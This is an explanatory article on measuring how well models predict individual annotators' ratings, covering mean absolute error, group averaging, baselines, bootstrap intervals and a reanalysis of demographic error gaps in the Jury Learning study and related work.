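# Measuring how well models predict individual annotators: mean absolute error, bootstrap intervals and significance tests across demographic groups

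## Predicting each person's rating and scoring the prediction

Per-annotator prediction is a task in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Its datasets record how individual people, called annotators or raters, judged individual texts, called items. For instance, each annotator might rate how toxic a comment is on a scale from 1 to 5. A model takes an item and some information about one annotator, such as an identifier, a demographic profile or a few earlier ratings, and predicts the rating that annotator gave. Researchers then measure how far each prediction is from the actual rating in the dataset. They usually summarize these distances by their average, the mean absolute error (MAE).

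Most NLP datasets used to come without individual ratings. Their makers took a majority vote among each item's annotators and treated the winner as the correct label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, describes three problems with this: some texts allow several valid readings, a majority can outvote the true experts, and minority views drop out of the data. A three-to-two vote also produces the same label as a five-to-zero vote, and the label doesn't show who dissented.

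Ratings can depend on who the annotators are. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 13,036 offensiveness ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments from 262 people, a sample that mirrors the US population in sex, age and race. The ratings are part of POPQUORN, a dataset that also covers three other tasks. In a regression that controls for the comment, Black annotators rated 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators on the five-point scale, and people aged 60 to 64 rated 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men and women did not differ significantly. These differences in average ratings are modest, but replacing the individual ratings with a majority label would have removed them.

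### The incomplete table

A dataset of this kind is a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because each annotator rates only some of the items. The offensiveness part of POPQUORN has 262 annotators and 1,500 comments, which makes 393,000 cells, and 3.3% of them contain ratings. Each annotator rated 50 comments, and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. Extra columns record the annotators' demographic attributes, which in POPQUORN are gender, race, age and education. Each attribute is a demographic axis, and each value of it defines a group, so each person belongs to one group on every axis.

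Here is a corner of an invented dataset with a single axis. Item 4 went to other annotators.

| Annotator | Group | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | – |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | – |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | – |
| *Model's prediction for everyone* | | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |

Write $y_{ai}$ for the rating that annotator $a$ gave item $i$, $\hat{y}_{ai}$ for the prediction, and $n$ for the number of ratings in the test set. Then

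$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(a,i)} \left| y_{ai} - \hat{y}_{ai} \right|$$

where the sum runs over the filled cells only. The model misses A by one point on all three items. It misses B by one point once, and C by 2, 1 and 0 points. Group 1 therefore has an MAE of 4/6 = 0.67 and group 2 an MAE of 3/3 = 1.00.

There are two common ways to combine these into one figure. The pooled average counts every rating equally and gives 7/9 = 0.78. The group-equal average takes the mean of the two group figures and gives 0.83. The choice between them can determine which model ranks first. For example, a rival model might predict 2, 2 and 5 for everyone. Its pooled MAE is 0.67, a clear improvement, but its group-equal average is still 0.83 because group 1's error falls to 0.33 while group 2's rises from 1.00 to 1.33. Anyone who compares only the pooled figures will choose the rival, even though it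 predicts C's ratings less accurately.

The group-equal average also has a weakness, because C alone makes up half of it. If C had rated the first item 5 instead of 4, the group-equal average would have risen by 0.17 and the pooled average by 0.11. The imbalance is far worse in a dataset with hundreds of annotators and a group of three.

"Group error" can also mean the error in a group's average rating. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) scores models on individual ratings and also at the group and population levels, where it averages the ratings and the predictions for each item before comparing them. Averaging first lets individual errors cancel. In the toy table, the three annotators' mean ratings for the items are 2.33, 2.67 and 4.67, so the model's predictions of 2, 3 and 5 are each off by 0.33, while the individual MAE is 0.78. *Multi-Perspective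 LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a group-equal average of the errors in each group's estimated mean rating, so its figures are not comparable with per-annotator MAEs.

Group-level scores also depend on how many annotators from each group rated an item. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), a study of large language models (LLMs) that answer in the role of a demographic group, had many items with only one Black or only one Asian annotator. When the study kept one random annotation per group for each item, the gaps between groups shrank substantially for its base models, and a few changed sign.

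### Why the median wins

The first item's ratings were 1, 2 and 4. If the model had to predict the same number for everyone, predicting the median, 2, would give absolute errors of 1, 0 and 2, which average 1.00. Predicting the mean, 2.33, would give absolute errors of 1.33, 0.33 and 1.67, which average 1.11. The mean does better on squared error, with an average of 1.56 compared with 1.67 for the median.

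Raising the prediction above 2 moves it closer to C but away from the other two annotators, and lowering it moves it closer to A but away from the other two. Absolute error is lowest at the median because moving in either direction brings the prediction closer to no more than half of the annotators. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general rule: the best forecast under absolute error is the median of the forecaster's probability distribution, and the best under squared error is the mean. In his simulation of a volatile asset, a forecaster who knew and reported the true mean every day had an MAE of 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a forecaster who said 0.05 every day. When the informed forecaster used the same knowledge to report medians instead, the MAE fell to 0.86.

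Squared error is a typical training objective for models that output a number, and it pulls the output toward the mean of the ratings that are plausible for the annotator and item. Evaluation by MAE then penalizes the model for predicting the mean instead of the median. The penalty is largest where ratings are skewed, as toxicity ratings often are, with many 1s and few 4s and 5s. Rounding to the nearest whole rating does not always help. For ratings of 1, 1 and 4, the mean is exactly 2, with an MAE of 1.33, while the median is 1, with an MAE of 1.00. A developer can train on absolute error instead, or have the model output a probability for each rating and report the median. If only one of the models being compared was built this way, part of the difference in MAE reflects the training objective rather than how well either model captures the annotators.

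### Comparing across scales

MAE is measured in points on the rating scale, so it is easy to interpret but can't be compared directly between different scales. An error of one point is a quarter of the range on a 1 to 5 scale but only a hundredth of the range on a 0 to 100 scale.

LeWiDi-2025, the third Learning with Disagreements competition, had to deal with this because two of its four datasets used different rating scales. In one, annotators rated the sarcasm of a reply from 1 to 6. In the other, four annotators rated from −5 to 5 how far two questions paraphrase each other. The organisers, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, scored both with the average normalised absolute distance (ANAD):

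$$\text{ANAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{m_i}\frac{\left| t_{ik} - p_{ik} \right|}{s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $m_i$ the number of annotators who rated item $i$, $t$ the true rating, $p$ the prediction and $s$ the range of the scale (5 for sarcasm, 10 for paraphrase). The organisers' formula also multiplies by 100, though their leaderboard prints fractions. Multiplying those fractions by the range gives the error back in points:

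| | Sarcasm: ANAD | in points | Paraphrase: ANAD | in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (team) | 0.156 | 0.78 | 0.119 | 1.19 |
| twinhter (team) | 0.228 | 1.14 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| Most frequent rating | 0.239 | 1.20 | 0.362 | 3.62 |
| Random rating | 0.352 | 1.76 | 0.367 | 3.67 |

The winners on sarcasm and paraphrase had similar errors in points (0.78 and 0.80), but as a share of the scale, the paraphrase error is about half the sarcasm error. This comparison is still unreliable, because dividing by the range corrects for the length of the scale but not for the difficulty of the data. Always predicting the most frequent rating gives an error of 0.239 of the scale on sarcasm and 0.362 on paraphrase. Relative to that baseline, the sarcasm winner reduced the error by 35% and the paraphrase winner by 78%.

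ANAD also averages within each item before it averages across items. This makes no difference when every item has the same number of annotators, so the toy model scores 0.78/4 = 0.19 either way. Without A's and B's ratings of the first item, the pooled MAE is 6/7 = 0.86 but the item-by-item average is 1.11, because C's two-point error becomes the first item's average and has the same weight as the other items' averages. Normalised errors are therefore comparable only if they weight the ratings in the same way.

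### What other measures add

Xu and Jurgens list MAE alongside two other measures that researchers compute for individual annotators, root mean squared error and macro F1. Researchers also often report correlation. Each of these three other measures captures information that MAE, as an average distance, leaves out.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more. In the toy table it is 0.82 for group 1 and 1.29 for group 2. This gap of 0.47 is larger than the MAE gap of 0.33 because of the single two-point miss on C. Hodson (2022) argues in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that the choice should follow the distribution of the errors, with RMSE for normally distributed errors and MAE for errors that follow the more sharply peaked and heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. Errors on a five-point scale follow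 neither distribution exactly because they are bounded and take only a few values, so for ratings the choice depends in practice on whether one two-point miss does more harm than two one-point misses.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether predictions go up when ratings go up. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, asked three LLMs to read interviews and predict how each speaker had answered ten personality questions on a 1 to 5 scale. One model, DeepSeek, had the lowest MAE on several questions, about 1.2 points, but also the lowest average correlation, often near zero or negative. A model can reach that MAE without tracking differences between people, because always answering 3 would also produce an MAE of 1.2 if people's answers were spread evenly over the five points.

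Across all nine ratings in the toy table, the correlation between prediction and rating is 0.72, even though the model predicts the same rating for everyone who rated a given item. The correlation comes entirely from differences between items. Detecting this requires a correlation computed within an item, across the people who rated it, but here that correlation is undefined because the predictions within an item never vary.

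F1 treats ratings as categories. For each category, it combines precision (the share of the model's 4s that were correct, for example) and recall (the share of actual 4s that the model predicted as 4s). Macro F1 averages these scores over the categories. A third of the toy ratings are 4s and the model never predicts a 4, so its F1 for that category is zero. On a toxicity dataset where 90 ratings in 100 are 1 and the rest are 5, a model that always predicts 1 has an MAE of only 0.4, even though it identifies none of the toxic comments. F1, however, ignores the size of an error, so a miss of one point counts the same as a miss of four.

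### The predictor that knows nothing about the person

An MAE is hard to interpret without a trivial predictor's score for comparison. The useful range has an upper limit at the error of a constant prediction, and its lower limit is above zero because annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, according to a figure that Xu and Jurgens cite. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted several LLMs with ten of an annotator's earlier ratings. On sarcasm, Llama 3.1 70B reached an ANAD of 0.226, or 1.13 points on a six-point scale, which was only slightly better than the 0.238 from always predicting the most frequent rating. GPT-4o was clearly better than both, at 0.172.

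The median of the training ratings is a stronger baseline than the most frequent rating, because it is the constant that minimises mean absolute error on those ratings. The LeWiDi organisers say they kept their baselines minimal so as not to discourage participants.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets. Three of the algorithms were plain averages: the mean of all training ratings, the mean of the annotator's own ratings, and the mean of other people's ratings of the item. Most families of algorithms did better than the averages overall, but on some datasets the averages, especially the item mean, beat all the other algorithms.

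The item mean deserves the most attention because it predicts well without using any information about the person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared it with LLM predictions of individual survey answers in four public datasets, using a common 0 to 100 scale. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 with a full description of each participant had an average error of 24.2 points, while the mean answer of the other participants had an average error of 23.1. The item mean had the lower error in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The paper also reviewed 52 empirical papers that use LLMs in place of human respondents. Six of these compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement measure, but none reported the item mean's score for comparison.

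Comparing the LLM with the item mean is unfair if the claim is that a model can replace a survey nobody has run, because the item mean uses human answers to the question being predicted and the LLM had none. But the comparison is right for testing the claim that the model predicts individuals, since any advantage from knowing the individual should produce a lower error than predicting the average answer.

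MAE can also understate how well a model predicts individual differences. Ahn and colleagues subtracted each item's mean from both the answers and the predictions, then correlated the remainders. The squared correlation for GPT-4.1 was 4.4%, and it fell to almost zero when they assigned each participant's predictions to someone else. The model's predictions therefore contained a little information about individuals, even though their average error was worse than that of a predictor with no such information.

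An item baseline must exclude the rating it is being tested on. The rival predictor from earlier, which predicted 2, 2 and 5, used the median rating of each toy item. Its MAE of 0.67 is better than the model's 0.78, but those medians include the ratings they are scored on. Predicting each rating from only the other two annotators' ratings raises the MAE to 1.22. The effect of this leakage is very large with three annotators per item but hardly matters with several hundred.

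A further baseline uses demographics without any language model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four LLMs on individual answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. A simple demographic lookup predicted 58.9% of the answers correctly, and none of the four LLMs did better. A logistic regression reached 62.2%. A lookup of this kind is the natural baseline for any model that is said to predict better by using annotators' demographics.

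### Intervals, p-values and the bootstrap

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given different scores. The paraphrase data in LeWiDi-2025 had only 50 test items. One team scored 0.491 on it, while predicting the most frequent rating scored 0.362, a difference of 1.3 points on the original scale. Yet the organisers' test found no significant difference between the two, and they shared a rank.

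A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value 95% of the time. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It is not the probability that the effect is absent. Lowmanstone and colleagues studied which annotators are hard to predict, using squared error divided by the squared range of the scale. The error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033, well above zero; p-value about 0.00000002). It rose by 0.001 for each standard deviation decrease in the number of items an annotator had rated (95% interval −0.001 to 0.003; p-value 0.158). This second interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with a small increase, a small decrease or no effect.

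Formulas for such intervals exist for simple averages of independent observations. Errors in a table of annotators and items are not independent, and a group-equal average is not a simple average, so researchers often use the bootstrap, which replaces the formula with repeated recomputation. The basic version, the percentile bootstrap, goes like this:

1. Compute the score on the real test set. It can be an MAE, a group-equal average, or the difference between two models' MAEs.
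2. Draw units from the test set at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set has as many units as the old. Some units will turn up several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the same score on the new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Lowmanstone and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The values at the two cuts are the ends of the 95% interval.

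When the score is a difference between two models, each bootstrap resample should keep both models' predictions with each rating, so that it compares the models on the same ratings. A hard item then worsens both models' results, and most of its effect cancels out in the difference. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports paired intervals of this kind for each LLM's margin over the demographic lookup.

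Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value distinctly less often than 95% of the time. A demographic group with only a handful of annotators is a small sample, however many ratings each of them gave. Step 2 also does not specify whether a "unit" is a single rating, an item with all its ratings, or an annotator with all of theirs, and the width of the interval can depend heavily on this choice.

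## Group errors reported without intervals in the jury learning study

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model that predicts how toxic each individual annotator would find a comment. The model is now used mainly as a baseline for newer ones. Gordon and colleagues urged developers to split every performance figure by group, and they did so for their own model, but they printed no intervals. Readers therefore can't tell from the table alone which gaps between groups are larger than chance would produce. The annotator counts they printed are enough for a rough answer.

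The jury learning system was built for content moderation. A moderator specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and returns the verdict of the median jury. The system works only if the model predicts individuals accurately, so the main test compared its predictions with individuals' actual ratings.

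### The data and the model

The ratings came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). Kumar and colleagues paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). Participants rated comments in batches of 20, and each comment received five ratings. To include contentious material, the researchers chose half of the comments from those with middling to fairly high scores from an automatic toxicity classifier, the range in which raters in a pilot study had agreed least. All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Errors on this dataset are therefore probably higher than they would be on a random sample of online comments.

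The jury learning model predicts a single rating from the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. A language model trained on tweets turns the comment into a list of numbers, and the system learns a list of 32 numbers for each annotator and each demographic group. A network borrowed from recommender systems combines these lists, partly by multiplying features together, so it can learn, for example, that one annotator reacts strongly to one kind of comment. The model was trained to minimize squared error, so the mismatch between means and medians described earlier applies here too.

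The test set had 24,545 ratings from 11,262 people on 5,000 comments that were left out of training. Most of these people had other ratings in the training data. Each annotator had rated at least 20 comments, and on average 2.2 of those ratings fell in the test set, which usually left 18 or more for learning that person's habits.

### What removing the identifier isolates

A standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment for all annotators had an MAE of 0.90. The jury learning model without annotator identifiers, which used only the comment and the annotator's groups, had an MAE of 0.81. Adding identifiers reduced the MAE to 0.61.

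The second and third models form an ablation, a comparison that removes one part of a model to measure what it contributes. They share an architecture and a training set, so the 0.20 difference between them comes from the identifier. With 24,545 test ratings, that difference is far outside sampling error.

The difference of 0.09 between the first two models is harder to interpret. Gordon and colleagues attribute it to group information, but they had trained the standard classifier on aggregated labels and without the recommender network. Some of the improvement may come from those changes. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, point out a further gap: no version of the model had identifiers without group information. Laid out by input, the experiment looks like this:

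| | Without identifier | With identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without group information | not run | not run |
| With group information | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The standard classifier's 0.90 doesn't belong in the upper left cell because the classifier is a different kind of model. Without the upper right cell, we can't tell whether group information helps a model that already has the annotator's identity. It may not, because one person's 18 ratings already reflect much of what that person has in common with their group.

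The value of an identifier also depends on the model that uses it. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used the same data and also tested on 5,000 comments, but they described each annotator to a language model in ordinary sentences. Their MAE was 0.88 with the text alone and 0.79 with demographics. Adding an identifier to the demographics raised it to 0.85. They suggest that a language model makes poor use of an arbitrary code. Their identifiers were also less exact, because the dataset's responses had none and they treated each distinct set of survey answers as one person. When they instead added answers about people's online experiences and opinions to the demographics, the MAE fell to 0.69. Identifiers may therefore help in jury learning partly because they capture attitudes that a few survey questions could also have captured.

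Gordon and colleagues did not report the error of a constant predictor, so the standard classifier's MAE of 0.90 is hard to judge. Always answering 0, "not at all toxic", would give an MAE equal to the average rating. Kumar and colleagues reported that the median rating was 0 for 53% of comments, 1 or 2 for 39%, and 3 or 4 for 8%. The average of these medians is between about 0.6 and 1.1, and the average individual rating is probably somewhat higher because the ratings are skewed. The standard classifier may therefore be little better than always answering 0, or even worse. The full model, with an MAE of 0.61, is probably better than that.

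### Supplying the missing intervals

The table below gives the errors by race and gender. The last column is a rough 95% margin for the jury learning figure and doesn't come from the paper.

| Group | Annotators | Standard classifier | Jury learning | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 | ±0.01 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 | ±0.03 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 | ±0.02 |
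| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 | ±0.05 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 | ±0.01 |
| Men | 6,077 | 0.94 | 0.61 | ±0.01 |
| Women | 6,985 | 0.86 | 0.60 | ±0.01 |

The margins rest on the standard error, which measures how much an average would typically vary from one sample to another. For a group with $A_g$ annotators who gave $r$ test ratings each, it is

$$\text{SE}_g = \frac{s}{\sqrt{r A_g}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors. A 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side. Here $r$ is 24,545/11,262 = 2.2, and $s$ is an assumption, 0.7 points. If the errors followed a normal distribution with an MAE of 0.61, the standard deviation of their absolute values would be 0.46, and for a Laplace distribution it would be 0.61, so 0.7 is on the cautious side. The formula also treats all ratings as independent, although one person's errors tend to resemble each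 other, which makes the true margins somewhat wider.

Gordon and colleagues highlighted the gap between Asian and Black annotators. The standard classifier's error was 35% higher for Black annotators (1.12 against 0.83), while the new model's was only about 5% higher (0.65 against 0.62). The new model's two figures have standard errors of 0.017 and 0.011, so the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.017^2 + 0.011^2} \approx 0.020$. The new model's gap of 0.03 is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With the same standard error, the standard classifier's gap of 0.29 would be about 14 standard errors. Its larger errors probably vary more, but even if $s$ were as large as each group's own MAE, the gap would still be about 11 standard errors. The standard classifier was clearly worse for Black annotators, and the new model clearly reduced the difference by a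 large amount.

But Asian and Black annotators were the best and worst predicted racial groups only for the standard classifier. The new model predicted Hispanic annotators best, with a mean absolute error of 0.57, so the range across the four racial groups fell from 0.29 to 0.08, not to 0.03. The gap of 0.08 is about three standard errors, but choosing the two extremes after seeing the results makes it look more convincing than it is. The comparison between Black and White annotators is more precise because both groups are large, and their gap of 0.05 is about four standard errors. The model probably still predicts Black annotators' ratings a little less accurately than White annotators', which the published comparison with Asian annotators doesn't show.

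The gap between men and women shrank from 0.08 with the standard classifier to 0.01. The remaining gap is about one standard error and could be entirely due to rounding to two decimals.

### A group of 54

The study also looked at combinations of attributes. The smallest group was Hispanic conservative men, with 54 annotators. At 2.2 ratings each, they contributed about 118 test ratings. The standard error is 0.7/√118 = 0.064, so the 95% margin is roughly ±0.13. An MAE of 0.61 for this group would be compatible with a true value from 0.48 to 0.74, a range more than three times as wide as the spread across the four racial groups. A margin of ±0.03 would require about 2,100 ratings, or about 960 annotators from this group.

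A sample of 118 ratings could still show that the new model beats the standard classifier within the group. Both models predict the same ratings, and an improvement of around 0.3, similar to the overall one, would probably be easy to detect. Showing that the new model predicts this group as accurately as it predicts everyone else requires much more data, because these differences are only a few hundredths of a point. Gordon and colleagues made the second comparison when they examined whether performance was consistent across groups of different sizes.

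The researchers also scored the models on juries designed by 16 moderators. These juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, so small groups counted for much more than in the pooled average. The standard classifier's MAE rose from 0.90 to 1.05, while the new model's rose only from 0.61 to 0.62. The researchers drew jurors 100 times for each jury design, which reduces the noise from the choice of jurors but does not add people to the dataset. Only about 1% of Kumar and colleagues' participants were non-binary, which would be little more than 100 people in the test set, so the same few people must have been drawn repeatedly.

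Fleisig and colleagues later listed the groups that their model predicted best and worst. Non-binary people, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders were among the best predicted, with MAEs below 0.66, and transgender people and those with doctorates were among the worst, with MAEs above 1.24. Chance tends to put small groups at both ends of such a list, because averages over few ratings vary most. Liberals and independents were also among the worst predicted, but this can't be true of the whole test set. Together they make up 67% of the dataset's participants, so errors above 1.24 would put the overall MAE above 0.83, and it was 0.69. The list presumably covers only comments aimed at the annotator's own group, a much smaller set of ratings.

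### Counts that exceed the total

In the jury learning table, the annotator counts by race, gender and political affiliation each sum to more than the stated total of 11,262. The four racial groups sum to 12,102, and men and women to 13,062. Liberals (5,388), independents (3,764) and conservatives (3,687) sum to 12,839.

People could tick several boxes for race, which explains the excess there, but they could choose only one answer for gender and politics. Some people may have taken the survey more than once and answered differently. Many did take it repeatedly, because five ratings for each of 107,620 comments make about 26,900 batches of 20, and only 17,280 people took part. But for this to explain the excess for gender, at least 1,800 people, 16% of the stated total, would have to appear as both men and women.

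The group counts may instead come from a larger set of annotators than the total. Kumar and colleagues report that 46% of their participants were men, 52% women, 40% liberal, 27% independent and 27% conservative. Dividing each group's count by its percentage gives a total between 13,200 and 13,900. Changed answers would probably have inflated the political counts more than the gender counts, so the similar totals are evidence for the larger set, though not proof. With about 13,400 annotators, each would have an average of 1.8 test ratings instead of 2.2, and the margins for the groups would be about 9% wider. None of the comparisons above would change.

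### Hard to predict or badly modelled

A group's MAE can be high because the model misunderstands the group or because its members' ratings vary more. An invented example separates the two. Ten ratings from group P are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Ten from group Q are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The best constant prediction for each group is its median, which gives an MAE of 0.50 for P and 1.30 for Q. Suppose that a model has an MAE of 0.45 for P and 0.78 for Q:

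| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's own median | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Error of the model | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Model's error divided by the median's | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The model has a higher MAE in Q than in P, but it removes 40% of the error that the median leaves in Q and only 10% in P. The last row is the baseline-relative error. A value of 1 means the model does no better than a constant, and lower values mean it has learned more about what distinguishes the group's ratings from one another. This measure doesn't replace the MAE, because users in group Q still receive less accurate predictions.

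The standard classifier's error in the jury learning table is the wrong denominator for this measure, because it mixes variation within a group with any difference between the group and the majority. The classifier's training labels combined everyone's ratings, and most annotators were White. Dividing each group's MAE by the classifier's error for that group gives 0.65/1.12 = 0.58 for Black annotators and 0.62/0.83 = 0.75 for Asian annotators, so Black annotators appear better modelled than Asian annotators despite having the highest MAE of any group.

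Suppose the classifier predicts 1 for every comment. Its error for a group is one point if every member answers 2, and also if half answer 0 and half answer 2. Knowing the group lets a model remove the whole error in the first case but doesn't help in the second. Predicting the group's own median therefore gives an error of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The standard classifier's error of 1.12 for Black annotators could come from a difference between the group's answers and the prediction, from disagreement within the group, or from both. Kumar and colleagues found that belonging to a racial or ethnic minority multiplied the odds of calling a comment toxic by only 1.13. However, they treated all minorities as one group and held religion and other traits constant, so their result doesn't settle the question for Black annotators.

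The group's median over all its ratings is easy to compute but ignores differences between comments. A stronger baseline would predict each rating from other members' ratings of the same comment. This isn't feasible for the smaller groups in the jury learning data, because with five randomly assigned raters per comment, fewer than one comment in twenty would have two or more Asian annotators. For the same reason, different groups have mostly rated different comments, as Orlikowski and colleagues note, and they compare models only within each group. A practical alternative is to train a text-only model on each group's own ratings and use its test error as the denominator. That error is also an estimate, so an interval for the relative error has to reflect the uncertainty in both the numerator and the denominator.

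## What individual error can and cannot show about demographic information

The jury learning experiment did not show how much an annotator's demographic groups help a model predict that person's ratings, because it lacked a matching model without demographic information. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, by Yifan Wang and colleagues, makes that comparison for LLMs. Demographic information hardly changed the accuracy of predictions for individuals but clearly improved the averages of those predictions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information has a real benefit, which personal variation obscures in individual scores. Their statistical argument is correct, but it explains only part of their results.

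### Three levels of scoring

The study used three datasets: DICES, with an average of 81 ratings per item; D3CODE, with 33 per item from people in 21 countries; and POPQUORN, with 9. Each rating was a yes-or-no answer on whether the text was offensive. The researchers prompted nine LLMs and trained four of the smaller ones on annotators' answers. Each model had three versions. The first received only the text, and the second also received the annotator's demographic profile. The third received both and, before predicting, wrote a short passage about whether the annotator's group would read the text differently.

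They scored the individual predictions, as well as each item's average prediction within a demographic group (the group level) and among everyone who rated it (the population level).

Suppose two women and two men rate an item, and only the first woman answers yes. A model that predicts yes only for the second woman is wrong about both women, but it predicts the correct share of yes answers among women (one half) and among all four raters (one quarter).

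| | Individual: balanced accuracy | Group: squared error | Group: correlation | Population: squared error | Population: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompted models* | | | | | |
| Text only | 0.587 | 0.263 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.434 |
| With profile | 0.589 | 0.230 | 0.295 | 0.132 | 0.526 |
| With profile and reasoning | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.301 | 0.128 | 0.543 |
| *Trained models* | | | | | |
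| Text only | 0.583 | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.120 | 0.473 |
| With profile | 0.580 | 0.179 | 0.303 | 0.095 | 0.512 |
| With profile and reasoning | 0.565 | 0.181 | 0.298 | 0.075 | 0.519 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of yes answers and the share of no answers that the model predicted correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The profile barely changed balanced accuracy in prompted models and slightly lowered it in trained ones. At the group and population levels, every improvement in squared error and correlation was statistically significant.

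The measures in the table change along with the level, which exaggerates the contrast. The trend is the same but far weaker in balanced accuracy, which is available at all three levels. For prompted models with profile and reasoning, the gain over text alone was 0.001 for individuals, 0.009 for groups and 0.017 for the population. For trained models, the changes were −0.018, −0.003 and +0.002, in the same order.

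The significance tests treat each pairing of a model with a dataset as one observation, which gives 27 observations for prompted models and 12 for trained ones. All of them come from the same three test sets, one of which has only 77 items. A significant result therefore means that the gain was consistent across models on these items and annotators, but it is weak evidence that the gain would hold for new items or annotators.

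### A baseline, a shift and a residual

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each rating into three parts:

$$y = c + \delta + \varepsilon$$

The baseline $c$ is the average rating a broad pool of people would give the item. The shift $\delta$ is how far people with this annotator's demographic profile depart from that baseline. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the rest of this annotator's rating, and it averages zero. On a five-point scale, a rating of 4 might consist of a baseline of 2.6, a shift of 0.2 and a residual of 1.2. A demographic profile can help a model estimate the shift of 0.2 but not the residual of 1.2.

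The shifts are small in these datasets. No single demographic axis explained more than 6.2% of the variation among ratings of the same item in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

These percentages are shares of variance, which is measured in squared units, so they overstate the possible effect on MAE. Removing 6.2% of the variance reduces the standard deviation by about 3%, because √0.938 = 0.969. If the errors are roughly normal, MAE falls by the same proportion. Even if each of POPQUORN's four axes explained the full 2.6% and none overlapped, a model that predicted every group effect perfectly would reduce MAE by about 5%.

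Averaging changes the proportions. Suppose a model that ignores demographics is off by the same amount $b$ for all $n$ people in a group, and their residuals are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The error of its average prediction is $b - \bar\varepsilon$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the mean of the residuals. Squaring this gives $b^2 - 2b\bar\varepsilon + \bar\varepsilon^2$. The middle term averages zero, and the last averages $\sigma^2/n$, so

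$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging over a group shrinks the residual part of the squared error but does not change the systematic part, $b^2$. The systematic part is therefore a small share of the total for one person and a large share for a big group.

This clean split holds only for squared error. The absolute value of $b - \bar\varepsilon$ can't be divided into a part for $b$ and a part for $\bar\varepsilon$. If the residuals are normal and $s = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the expected absolute error is

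$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-b^2/2s^2} + b\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{s}\right) - 1\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table below uses a residual standard deviation of 1 and a systematic error of 0.2, and shows what happens when a better model removes that error.

| People averaged | MAE before | MAE after | Reduction | Squared error before | Squared error after | Reduction |
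|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.798 | 2% | 1.040 | 1.000 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.312 | 0.266 | 15% | 0.151 | 0.111 | 26% |
| 25 | 0.233 | 0.160 | 32% | 0.080 | 0.040 | 50% |
| 81 | 0.203 | 0.089 | 56% | 0.052 | 0.012 | 76% |

The same improvement looks negligible in the first row and very large in the last. Individual MAE barely changes because correcting the prediction by 0.2 moves it closer to 54% of people and further from the other 46%. A real and complete correction can therefore reduce individual MAE by only 2%.

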